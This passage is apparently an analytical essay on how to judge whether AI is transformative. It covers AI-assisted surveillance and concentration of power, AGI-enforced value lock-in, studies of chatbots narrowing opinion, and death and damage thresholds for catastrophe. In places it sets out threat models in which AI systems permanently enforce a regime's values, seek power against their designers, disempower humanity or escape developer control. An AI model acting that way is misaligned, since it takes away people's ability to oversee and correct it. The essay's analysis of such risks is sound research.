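*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that AI already helps a government control its people. According to MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges*, the researchers gathered 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 and almost 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found that local authorities bought more facial recognition technology after unrest in their area.

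It is harder to show that the technology reduced later protests, because places that buy it differ from places that don't. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which governments can't control and which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that favors protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition. The companies that won the contracts went on to develop more new products, for commercial customers as well as the government. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a later paper by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese facial recognition, particularly in years when they had domestic unrest.

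This is evidence for one part of the mechanism, but it falls far short of a transformation. China was an autocracy before it had these cameras, and police officers still have to arrest the protesters the cameras identify. In November 2022, after years of such purchases, protests against covid restrictions spread to many Chinese cities. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, although the economy and the spread of the virus probably mattered too.

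### Who controls the leading models?

In 2026, control of the companies that build the most capable AI became a public issue. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, its seven co-founders arranged to keep 50.1% of the vote through a single special share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). That vote covers general shareholder matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

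Founders often keep this kind of control. Mark Zuckerberg's and Elon Musk's companies have used similar arrangements (Lichtenberg, 2026). Seven people can decide a great deal about how Anthropic's model, Claude, behaves, but they can't tax or arrest anyone, and customers who dislike their decisions can switch to a competitor's model.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is closer to a contest over political power. The company wanted assurances that the government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's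 ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A month earlier, a court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would use developers' ability to make models refuse orders as a safeguard, but the same ability worried the government. Developers who can make a model refuse an illegal order can also make it refuse a legal one that they dislike. Courts, contracts and competitors still limit both sides of this dispute, so nobody has gained anything like control of a state. The ability would matter much more if the same models did most of the work of the army and the civil service.

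### Measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the share of the world's people who live in democracies, which is also one of Muehlhauser's six. Nord and colleagues find that it fell from 50% in 2005 to 26% in 2025. Much of the fall comes from India, which has about 18% of the world's people and which V-Dem stopped classifying as a democracy during those years. A single large country can also shift the share living in liberal democracies, which have strong courts and legislatures as well. That share was a little under 12% in the previous year's report, as Democracy Without Borders notes, and is 7% in the latest one. The United States, with about 4% of the world's people, accounts for most of the difference.

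V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index avoids these jumps by scoring each country from 0 to 1. To get a figure for the world, though, someone has to decide how much each country counts:

| How countries count | Peak | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.41 in 2012 | Down 10%, back to 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | Down 30%, back to 1978 |
| By territory | Not given | Back to 1989 |
| By GDP | 0.60 in 2000 | Down over 36%, lowest in more than 50 years |

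None of these figures shows what caused a concentration of power. Nord and colleagues find that the American legislature's power to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest point in over a century. They attribute this to the president's concentration of power, not to AI. To count a concentration of power as an effect of AI, a forecaster would therefore need separate evidence that it would not have happened without AI.

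A third approach is to estimate how many people's support a ruler needs. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call these supporters the winning coalition. A ruler with $1 billion to spend can give $1 million each to 1,000 essential supporters, but only $100 each to 10 million. In the second case, it makes more sense to spend the money on roads or schools that benefit everybody. So if AI shrinks the coalition, it changes both who can remove rulers and how rulers treat everyone else.

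Finally, forecasters could track who controls the computing power that advanced AI needs. This is difficult even for one company. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing shows $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, while Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Ownership is also complicated. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers to help finance it and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. A government could also take control of the machines without changing any of these contracts.

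To compare the four measures, imagine a democracy with 4% of the world's people and a quarter of its output. A president and 30 allies use AI to take lasting control. They keep holding elections, which they can't lose, and the world economy goes on growing at 3% a year. Suppose V-Dem's experts notice and cut the country's score from 0.7 to 0.1:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| World economic growth | 3% | 3% |
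| Share of people in democracies | 26% | 22% |
| Democracy index, countries equal | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Democracy index, by population | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Democracy index, by GDP | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| People whose support the ruler needs | Perhaps millions | About 30 |
| Control of computing power | Several companies | Possibly the same companies on paper |

The index that counts countries equally barely changes after the takeover, since the country is one of 179. The index weighted by GDP falls by about 39%, a larger percentage drop than in the past 25 years. The index weighted by population drops only slightly, and that drop could easily have some other cause.

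Every democracy measure would miss the same thing happening in a country that was already an autocracy. Suppose a ruling party has millions of members, and its officials and generals can obstruct their leader. Then 30 people who need none of them take over. The country's democracy score was already close to zero, so it could barely fall, and only the size of the ruling coalition would show the change.

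The size of the coalition is the hardest of the four to observe. Rulers don't disclose whose support they need, and may not know themselves until somebody refuses an order. Investigators could instead look at how much of the work machines do in the army, police and tax office, and how many people can command or stop those machines. Computing power would be more useful as an early warning than as a measure of political power, because a company could own most of the world's chips and still obey the courts.

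Democracy scores are easier to use in a forecast, but V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset every year, including the scores for past years. Forecasters should therefore specify which edition they will use to determine the result.

### One country or the whole world?

Dafoe doesn't specify where a radical change in power has to happen, so a takeover of one large country could satisfy his definition. Karnofsky's standard, an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, is much harder to meet. In 1933 Hitler took control of a country with about 3% of the world's people, and he went on to start the Second World War in Europe, yet the world wars fall well short of the industrial revolution on Open Philanthropy's charts. To meet Karnofsky's standard, an AI-assisted takeover would have to spread to other countries or last far longer than Hitler's did. It could spread if the country also gained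 a decisive strategic advantage over the others.

A threshold for the looser definition might require AI to let at most 100 people govern states with at least a tenth of the world's population or output, without needing anyone else's cooperation, for at least ten years. These numbers are arbitrary. They would exclude a coup in a small country, while the United States, China and India would each be large enough to qualify alone. The cooperation condition excludes today's autocracies, whose leaders still need human soldiers and officials. Nothing that happened by December 2026 comes close to meeting this threshold.

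Ten years wouldn't make the change permanent, and someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future might want a much longer period. But waiting a century would make the forecast useless to anyone hoping to prevent the takeover.

### Wider distribution of power

If a large enough concentration of power counts as transformative, a large enough spread of power should count too. The industrial revolution is an example, if Dafoe is right that its technologies favored workers and liberal institutions. AI could conceivably also spread power by giving people who can't afford lawyers or advisers a way to challenge officials and employers.

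However, the same numerical threshold wouldn't work in both directions. The share of people living in democracies rose from almost nothing in 1800 to about half in 2005, and is now 26%. If a forecaster required another change of 50 percentage points, a rise to 76% would count, but the end of democracy everywhere would not, because it would be a fall of only 26 points. It would make more sense to judge a fall by what share of the remaining democracy has disappeared and whether the people who lost power still have any way to get it back.

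## Can value lock-in count if it appears as a lack of change?

In 1750, slavery was legal in most of the world's empires, as it had been for thousands of years. Suppose their rulers had obtained machines that could enforce the laws of 1750 forever. A chart of slavery would have shown nothing unusual that year or for decades afterward. But Britain would never have passed its abolition act of 1833, and Brazil would never have freed its slaves in 1888.

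Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values or institutions shapes the future for a very long time and is very hard to change. It is hard to assess by the usual measure of transformative AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, plot world output and war-making capacity over about 4,000 years, and both curves bend sharply upward with the industrial revolution. Lock-in might cause no such bend and only prevent a later one.

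### Keyboards and values

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "lock-in" mainly for technologies that people rely on so widely that it's extremely hard to change course. Their examples include the QWERTY keyboard and nuclear weapons. Even if every country dismantled its warheads, people would still know how to build them.

People can still want something else under technological lock-in. Anyone who dislikes QWERTY can buy a different keyboard, and most people probably would switch if the benefits became large enough. Value lock-in affects what the people in charge want. If they hold the fixed values and can make sure their successors do too, nobody with the power to change course will want to.

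The most useful definition comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which the philosopher William MacAskill discusses in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Under this definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterward. Global value lock-in happens when this is true of the values of all powerful actors. An older definition by Riedel, in *What is lock-in*, required a single decision-maker for the whole world, while the newer one could cover several powers that hold each other in place.

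This partly solves the puzzle, because it makes lock-in a change in what could happen. The machines of 1750 would have cut the chance of abolition to almost nothing in a year when slavery stayed the same. But the definition doesn't say how much uncertainty has to disappear, and uncertainty can also fall because people learn something. If astronomers discovered that aliens would arrive and take over in 10,000 years, forecasters would become much surer about the distant future even though nobody had locked anything in.

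### How AI could preserve a goal

People who wanted their values to last have always had to rely on successors and written instructions. *Visualizations of the significance - persistence - contingency framework* (Jakob, 2022) mentions Scotscare, a charity founded when Scots in London were poor and faced discrimination. It still supports Scots in London, although they no longer face either problem, so the surviving instructions no longer serve the founders' purpose.

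Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would remove this limit. MacAskill sets out their argument using a dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement, for example by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
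4. As the working versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

The third step is the easiest to believe. Suppose there are ten sites, each with a 1% chance of losing its copy in any year, and the system replaces lost copies every year from the surviving ones. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. Over a billion years, the chance is about one in 100 billion. As with the missile launchers, this assumes the failures are independent, but a war or a hidden flaw could affect every site at once.

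The other steps need stronger assumptions. Developers must be able to give an AGI the goal they intend, since perfect copying would also preserve a mistake. The AGI must then apply that goal to new situations without changing it. People's values seem to be a mix of habits and intuitions, and if an AGI's values are similar, new experiences could shift them. Reloading the original version helps only if that version can understand the question. A system built in 2040 might be unable to judge a dispute in 2400 over beings that nobody had imagined when it was built. If it studies the dispute for long enough to judge it well, its own values might shift.

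The final condition is that nobody else is strong enough to destroy the institution. If all the conditions hold, Finnveden and colleagues think it could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They argue that such an institution is technologically feasible, not that anyone will build it.

Karnofsky used a similar idea to argue that this could be the most important century in history, but he called it one of the weakest parts of his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his main treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

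### From ten years of power to permanent power

One objection is that nothing has ever lasted like this. Empires and religions have always risen and fallen, so we might expect the effects of anything we do now to fade too. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. But the ball settles because of friction, so his reply works only if something similar will slow social change.

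MacAskill thinks several things could lock in a regime's values. Rulers might stop dying, or make copies of themselves. If Stalin had been able to copy himself, every member of the Politburo and the police could have been Stalin. Rulers could also design the next generation to approve of them, and they wouldn't need surveillance because they would know that nobody would rebel. Once scientists had discovered nearly everything, no new invention would upset the existing order.

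None of this has to be available at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government secure for ten years uses them to secure the next twenty, then uses those to secure the next forty. Ten stages of this kind would last 10,230 years. Everything depends on how quickly the danger to the regime falls:

| Risk that the regime falls | Chance of lasting 1,000 years or more |
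|---|---|
| 10% every ten years | About 1 in 38,000 |
| 10% in each stage, with stages doubling in length | At least 48% (seven stages, 1,270 years) |
| 10% in the first stage, halving in each later one | About 81%, even over unlimited time |

In the second case the regime still falls eventually. It lasts indefinitely only if the risk shrinks from one stage to the next. That condition is demanding, and history provides little support for it. MacAskill cites the Albigensian Crusade, which began in 1209 and killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect. Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. The crusade shows that people will go to great lengths to suppress a rival set of values, and that they can succeed. But preventing all future rivals is much harder than eliminating one for good, and less than two centuries later the Reformation split the Catholic Church.

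Competition could also end lock-in, because a regime that refuses to change could fall behind one that adapts. MacAskill replies that there may be no rival, or that defense may become so much easier than attack that rivals pose little threat. He suggests that defense could have this advantage between star systems, so whoever settled them first might keep them indefinitely. Countries could also bind themselves with treaties that AGI enforces. He accepts that every past period in which defense had the advantage, including the age of castles, ended. A single dominant power would need a decisive strategic advantage, which looked unlikely to come from military force alone.

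Outside shocks mainly threaten a regime in its early years. Better forecasting and technology might protect an established regime against floods and epidemics. But a rapid advance in AI would also bring new weapons and persuasive new ideologies just as the first such regime was trying to establish itself. MacAskill sees these dangers as a reason for leaders to impose controls, but they are also a reason to expect many of those leaders to fail.

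MacAskill isn't confident that lock-in will happen. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He used to be more skeptical of our era's importance, and argued that the present is very unlikely to be an especially influential time. Mogensen (2022) replies to that argument in *The hinge of history hypothesis*.

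### Significance, persistence and contingency

The essay *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* suggests drawing humanity's value at each moment as a curve. The value of changing our course is the area between the original curve and the new one. A locked-in world could follow a smooth curve and still lose an enormous amount of value, because the loss is the area between that curve and the one people would otherwise have followed.

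MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, divide this kind of estimate into three factors. Some event, such as a new law, causes a feature of the world to last for a total time T. Let ΔT be the part of that time that wouldn't have happened without the event, and ΔV the value the event adds. Then:

- **Significance** = ΔV / ΔT, the average value of each extra year.
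- **Persistence** = T, how long the feature lasts.
- **Contingency** = ΔT / T, the share of that time that depends on the event.

Multiplying them gives ΔV = Sig × Per × Con, because T and ΔT cancel. The formula is true by definition, so it isn't evidence for anything, but it's useful because people can often roughly guess each factor when they have no idea of the total.

Suppose an economic boom makes the world better by 100 units a year for 40 years, but other technologies would have brought half of those years of benefit anyway. Suppose also that a modest lock-in makes the world worse by 2 units a year for 10,000 years and wouldn't otherwise have happened.

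| | Boom | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Significance (units a year) | +100 | −2 |
| Persistence (years) | 40 | 10,000 |
| Contingency | 0.5 | 1 |
| Change in value | +2,000 | −20,000 |

In any single year, the boom's effect is 50 times as large as the lock-in's, and a growth test would detect only the boom. Over the whole period, the lock-in matters ten times as much. The two would be equal if the lock-in lasted 1,000 years.

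But nobody knows how long a lock-in would last. When V and T are uncertain, MacAskill and colleagues use their expected values. If the lock-in has a 5% chance of lasting 10,000 years and otherwise collapses after 50, its expected duration is 547.5 years and its expected loss is 1,095 units, so the boom matters more. With a 10% chance, the expected loss is 2,090 units and the lock-in matters more. No available evidence can distinguish a 5% chance from a 10% chance. Jakob makes the related point that unlikely outcomes can dominate such estimates, while good data about them is especially hard to get.

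The total alone would also be a poor test of whether AI is transformative. A bad keyboard that slowed every typist by a few seconds a day would do a lot of damage over 10,000 years, but it wouldn't be transformative. A threshold also needs a minimum significance, which could be based on the industrial revolution. If a regime in 1700 had enforced a permanent worldwide ban on engines and factories, people would have missed the huge gain in life expectancy that followed 1800. Preventing a change of that size is as large an effect as causing one. So a lock-in could count if it prevented changes in health, wealth or freedom as large as those that followed the industrial revolution, though this would be hard to judge because it requires estimating what would have happened without the lock-in.

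Existing definitions differ on this. Maas's wording covers irreversible effects, which include lock-in. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's property of practical irreversibility also fits, but their highest level of change requires a radical shift in measures of human progress as well, which a society with locked-in values might not show. Karnofsky's definition requires a "transition", and a society that can no longer change its values has been through one, though people may not notice it for a long time.

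### Do language models narrow opinion?

Researchers have begun to test a much milder process, in which people consult the same few language models and end up thinking alike. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worry about a loop in which models learn users' beliefs, reinforce them by repeating them back, and then learn the strengthened versions.

Qiu and colleagues model one AI and N − 1 people, all estimating the same unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. People treat the AI as an independent source even though some of what it tells them came from them, so they count the same evidence repeatedly. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group becomes confident in a false answer. Otherwise, it converges on the truth. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough to cross this threshold. They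 note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, so millions of users wouldn't automatically cross it. The result is also about questions with a true answer, which disagreements about values may not have.

They then simulated the loop with 100 agents and an "authority", all played by the small model GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, including whether population decline is good for young people. In each round the agents consulted the authority, which had only summarized their own views. On every topic the group converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

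Some of this agreement may come from using a language model to play the people. *More Is Not More* (2026) tested seven models on 100 open-ended questions and reports that their simulated opinions are systematically too similar, and that adding detail to the characters doesn't reliably help. Instructions also matter. In another group simulation, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), an AI told to be neutral pulled extreme views toward the middle.

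Qiu and colleagues also analyzed a year of real ChatGPT conversations from 167,062 people. They measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in what users wrote. Diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When they followed the most active users individually, all six estimates pointed toward less diversity, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and don't know what caused the drops. The data also cover only what people wrote to a chatbot, and people can ask about fewer subjects without changing their views on any of them.

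Experiments with people have found less narrowing. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six leading models. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group discussed travel. After policy conversations that lasted ten minutes on average, answers to questions about American politics had moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The spread of opinion grew by about 0.1 points, which was not clearly different from the control group. In earlier experiments where citizens discussed the same proposals with one another, the spread shrank by 0.13. However, the six models had very similar effects, so they could conceivably move a whole population in the same direction without bringing its members closer together.

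In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people debated controversial topics with a chatbot. Their opinions hardly changed, while the chatbot's answers moved closer to their views. When models change people's values, the change may not last. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes a temporary shift toward personal concerns. AI can also weaken fixed beliefs. One experiment, which Tomašev and colleagues cite in the paper below, found that short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months.

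Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, model a different danger. Personal assistants learn their users' values and then pull users back toward what they used to believe. Suppose conditions change at a steady speed v, people adjust to them at rate w, the assistant pulls with strength α, and it updates its picture of the user at rate λ. Leaving out friends and random exploration, their equations imply that people's values trail behind conditions by

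(v / w) × (1 + α / λ).

Without the assistant, the gap is v / w. With it, the gap is 11 times as large if α is 0.1 and λ is 0.01, but only twice as large if λ is also 0.1. The paper also describes a "trust trap" in its model, where people use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so both can become badly out of date without the user noticing. But as long as the assistant keeps learning, people still follow the changing conditions after a delay, so their values are not locked in. Values stay tied to the past only if the assistant never updates, and even then somebody could replace it.

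Much depends on the market for AI. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) predicts that people's decisions will become more alike if a few providers offer similar models, and that this effect will be weaker if people use varied models or distrust the models' advice. In the model used in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), an AI rewrites the messages people send each other, and the direction of its fixed bias affects where group opinion settles. But *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) raises the possibility that people will choose models based on politics, and that their feedback will then make the models less alike.

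We can learn very little from these results about lock-in on the scale of a civilization. They come from conversations of a few minutes, a year of chat logs, and simplified simulations. Companies can also retrain their models, and users can stop using them. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that enforces its rules whether people agree with them or not, so evidence that chatbots make opinions more varied would do little to weaken their argument. Narrower opinion would matter mainly if it left fewer people willing to object when somebody proposed such an institution.

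### When does the transformation happen?

Open Philanthropy thought the industrial revolution's impact might have been "essentially guaranteed" by 1810, decades before most of it appeared. A forecaster could date the transformation to either time.

Few people alive in 1810 could have picked that year. Thomas Malthus had argued in 1798 that population growth would keep most people poor, and most of the evidence up to then supported him. The date also depends on how high a probability counts as "essentially guaranteed". Someone who thinks that British coal and science made industry very likely could choose 1750, and a strict determinist could choose any date. A forecaster would have to specify a probability, such as 90%, and who estimates it.

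Lock-in makes the gap worse, because its main effects are the changes it prevents. Suppose a group of governments gives AI systems permanent control over enforcing its laws in 2035. In 2060, a reform movement fails that would have succeeded without those systems. By 2090, historians agree that the laws can't change. A forecaster could defend any of these three dates as the date of the impact. Only the first would help people who want to prevent the lock-in, and even that may be too late. A regime that reached MacAskill's escape velocity would have settled the outcome before it had the technology to make its rule permanent.

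A workable test could be whether the institution exists, so that judges wouldn't have to wait for its effects. For example, lock-in might count once AI systems enforce the same basic rules on at least half the world's people and, for ten years, nobody, including the people who set the systems up, has been able to change the rules or stop the systems. Judges would record the year the arrangement began and the year it passed the test. They could check who can retrain the systems and whether any proposed amendment has ever taken effect. The half and the ten years are arbitrary, and the rules would also have to meet the minimum significance. Ordinary constitutions wouldn't qualify. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would weaken its principle of human dignity, but human judges enforce it, and Germans could still adopt a new one.

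No arrangement like this existed in December 2026. The rule would also miss a case that MacAskill considers central, in which rulers could change course at any time but never do. A regime whose immortal dictator could end it would fail the test every year, and the only evidence of lock-in would be that the dictator had not ended it so far.

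## How bad must a catastrophe be to count?

A catastrophe would usually be much easier to notice than a lock-in, but people could still argue about whether it was large enough to count. A negative transformation is a lasting fall in human well-being as large as the rise that followed the industrial revolution. Covid killed more than seven million people and the Second World War killed tens of millions, but neither undid that rise.

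Muehlhauser used six measures to show how large that rise was, and he also tried to work out how many deaths could reverse it. He imagined a "reverse industrial revolution" in which, within a century or two, people would live about as badly as they did before 1760, or worse.

### The 15% estimate

Muehlhauser began with the deadliest events in recorded history, counting only those that lasted about three decades or less. The last column applies some of his estimates to today's population of about 8.3 billion.

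| Disaster | Share of world population killed | Same share today |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1345–1353 | 9.7% | 810 million |
| Genghis Khan's conquests, 1206–1227 | 9.5% | 790 million |
| An Lushan Rebellion in China, 755–763 | 5.6% | 460 million |
| Influenza pandemic, 1918–1919 | 3.3% | 270 million |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 2.9% | 240 million |
| First World War, 1914–1918 | 0.8% | 66 million |

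As far as he could tell, none of these left a lasting change on the scale of the industrial revolution. On a chart of world population, the Second World War is a small kink in a rising line. Since history offered no example of a negative transformation, he had to extrapolate:

1. He gave little weight to the medieval disasters. Living standards had hardly risen for thousands of years, so there wasn't much progress for a plague to derail.
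2. He took the worst disaster since the industrial revolution, treating the First World War and the 1918 influenza as one "double catastrophe" because they came so close together and the war made the epidemic worse. Together they killed about 4.1% of the world's people.
3. Even that didn't come close to a transformation, so he multiplied it by four, which gives 16.4%.
4. He rounded this to 15% to avoid false precision.

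In 2017, 15% of the world's people was about 1.1 billion. It is now about 1.25 billion.

Muehlhauser chose the factor of four "somewhat arbitrarily", and nothing in the history is a reason to choose four over three or ten. He would start to worry seriously about a transformation at 15%, but he didn't predict that 15% would be enough.

The starting figure is uncertain too. Researchers estimated from published records that the influenza killed 48.8 million people, but thought the true number might be as high as 100 million. Muehlhauser guessed 60 million. The same steps give a threshold of about 14% using 48.8 million deaths and 25% using 100 million.

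His estimate for the Black Death is a midpoint between 21 million and 68 million deaths. If the high figure is right, the plague killed about 17% of the world's people, so a disaster above his threshold has already happened without doing lasting damage on this scale. He could fairly reply that the medieval world is a poor guide to ours, but it's hard to say whether modern societies are more or less resilient. They know far more about medicine and engineering, but they also depend on power grids, fertilizer and long supply chains that a medieval village could do without.

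Muehlhauser quotes an analogy from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, in which someone who knows very little about trees is looking after a sapling. That person couldn't be confident that the sapling would still grow tall after losing 40% of its branches.

Muehlhauser allows that far fewer deaths might be enough, depending on who died and what else happened (his example is global authoritarian rule). Deaths are therefore better used as a warning sign than as the criterion. A more direct test would be whether world life expectancy, now about 73, falls by 36 years (roughly the size of the rise up to 2000) and stays that low for at least thirty years. The thirty years are arbitrary, but the test needs some minimum duration because life expectancy plunges in any year of mass death and has always recovered. Extinction would count automatically.

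### Mass death in economic statistics

The Black Death made many survivors richer. Fewer people shared the same farmland, and the real wages of English laborers roughly doubled over the following century. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Willem Jongman, who calls such an epidemic "a blessing in disguise for the survivors".

Something similar could happen in a modern economy. Suppose a disease kills 15% of the world's people, including 15% of workers, but leaves every machine and building intact. In the standard growth model, with two-thirds of income going to labor, output falls by about 10% (1 − 0.85^(2/3)), while output per survivor rises by almost 6%. If growth then returned to 3% a year, world output would pass its old peak in less than four years. Measured by output alone, the deaths of 1.25 billion people would look like a very bad recession. A nuclear war would reduce output much more,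 since it would also destroy factories and trade.

GDP also doesn't subtract the value of what a disaster destroys. If a war flattens a city, GDP falls because the city's businesses stop producing, but the value of the lost buildings isn't deducted, and rebuilding them counts as new output.

*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 2025) includes human extinction among its scenarios for the American economy. The article charts GDP per person since 1870, with several possible paths to 2050. One path continues the past trend of about 1.9% growth a year. Another adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, which makes Americans only a few thousand dollars richer in 2050. In the two "singularity" scenarios, AI surpasses human intelligence, and GDP per person either soars as scarcity ends or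 falls to zero as humanity dies out.

Wynne and Derr called the extreme paths hypothetical and saw little evidence for either. Richey complains in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that they don't come from a model. The zero is also questionable as a measurement, because GDP per person is output divided by population, which is undefined once both are zero. If machines kept producing while people died, output per person could rise sharply until the last person died.

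In the historical part of the chart, American growth averaged 1.9% a year over a period that included two world wars and the Great Depression. The United States escaped most of the wars' destruction, but a long-run growth rate can still be a poor guide to how many people died in that period.

### Putting a value on lives

Economists can measure deaths and growth on the same scale by asking how much people would pay to be safer. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, based largely on what people pay or accept for small changes in risk. At that value, the loss of 15% of a population comes to $1.5 million per person, or nearly 18 years of American output per person. By comparison, the fall in output in the example above lasted less than four years.

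The $10 million figure may not hold for such a large risk. It would also be a bad basis for a worldwide threshold. People in poor countries can't pay as much for safety, so the method would put a lower value on their deaths.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses this approach to ask how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), each year of using advanced AI raises consumption per person, c, by a rate g, and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Let u(c) be a person's well-being in a year and u′(c) the well-being from one more dollar. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as the expected loss, δ × u(c), is smaller than the gain, g × c × u′(c). Society should stop when the two are equal, at a level of consumption c* where

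v(c*) = g / δ, with v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American it is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. If AI brings 10% growth with a 1% yearly risk, g / δ is 10. People should then keep using AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 years of consumption.

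How long society should use the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, which Jones represents with a number γ. If γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, raising consumption 55-fold and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g / δ is 5, which is already below 6, so society should not start. Jones says these risks are made up for illustration.

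A second model has a single risk at the moment people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. These are the largest risks of extinction worth taking:

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

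When γ is above 1, consumption can raise well-being only up to a limit, so even infinite consumption doesn't justify much more risk than 10% growth does. Longer lives justify far more risk, because they are measured in the same units as the lives at stake.

The table also applies to Muehlhauser's 15%, because in this model the certain death of 15% of people lowers expected welfare as much as a 15% chance that everyone dies. An AI that brought 10% growth and killed 15% of humanity would make the world worse off if γ is 2 or 3, and better off if γ is close to 1. Economists mostly use values above 1, partly because lower ones imply that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption.

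If the same AI also halved the death rate, the outcome would be an improvement under the model in all three rows. This is a good reason not to use net welfare to decide whether AI is transformative. An AI that killed more than a billion people and doubled the life expectancy of the rest would have changed the world enormously in two ways, and a net figure would hide both. Forecasters should measure the harm before offsetting it with any benefits.

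Much smaller risks can justify a large response. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with Covid, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%. For AI, Jones finds that the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the effectiveness of the spending times the risk times the value of life. If 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01%, the risk is 1%, and a life is worth 180 years of consumption, the ratio is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

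In his fuller model, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade under the baseline assumptions, and averages 8.1% across 10 million simulations. In about a third of the simulations, it is optimal to spend nothing, mainly because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. *The Economics of p(doom)* also finds that unlikely catastrophes justify very large spending on safety, and that in some cases people would do better not to build transformative AI.

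### Damage thresholds in research and law

People who want to prevent catastrophes set their thresholds far below a transformation, because small risks can be worth acting on. In a 2021 report on AI that seeks power against its designers' wishes, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used damage of more than $1 trillion as one step in a longer argument. That is about 1% of yearly world output, and less than Covid cost. He gave only a 40% chance that AI that had done this much damage would go on to permanently disempower nearly all of humanity.

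California's threshold is a thousand times lower in dollars. Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a leading AI model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Large developers must publish plans for managing such risks, and developers must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days.

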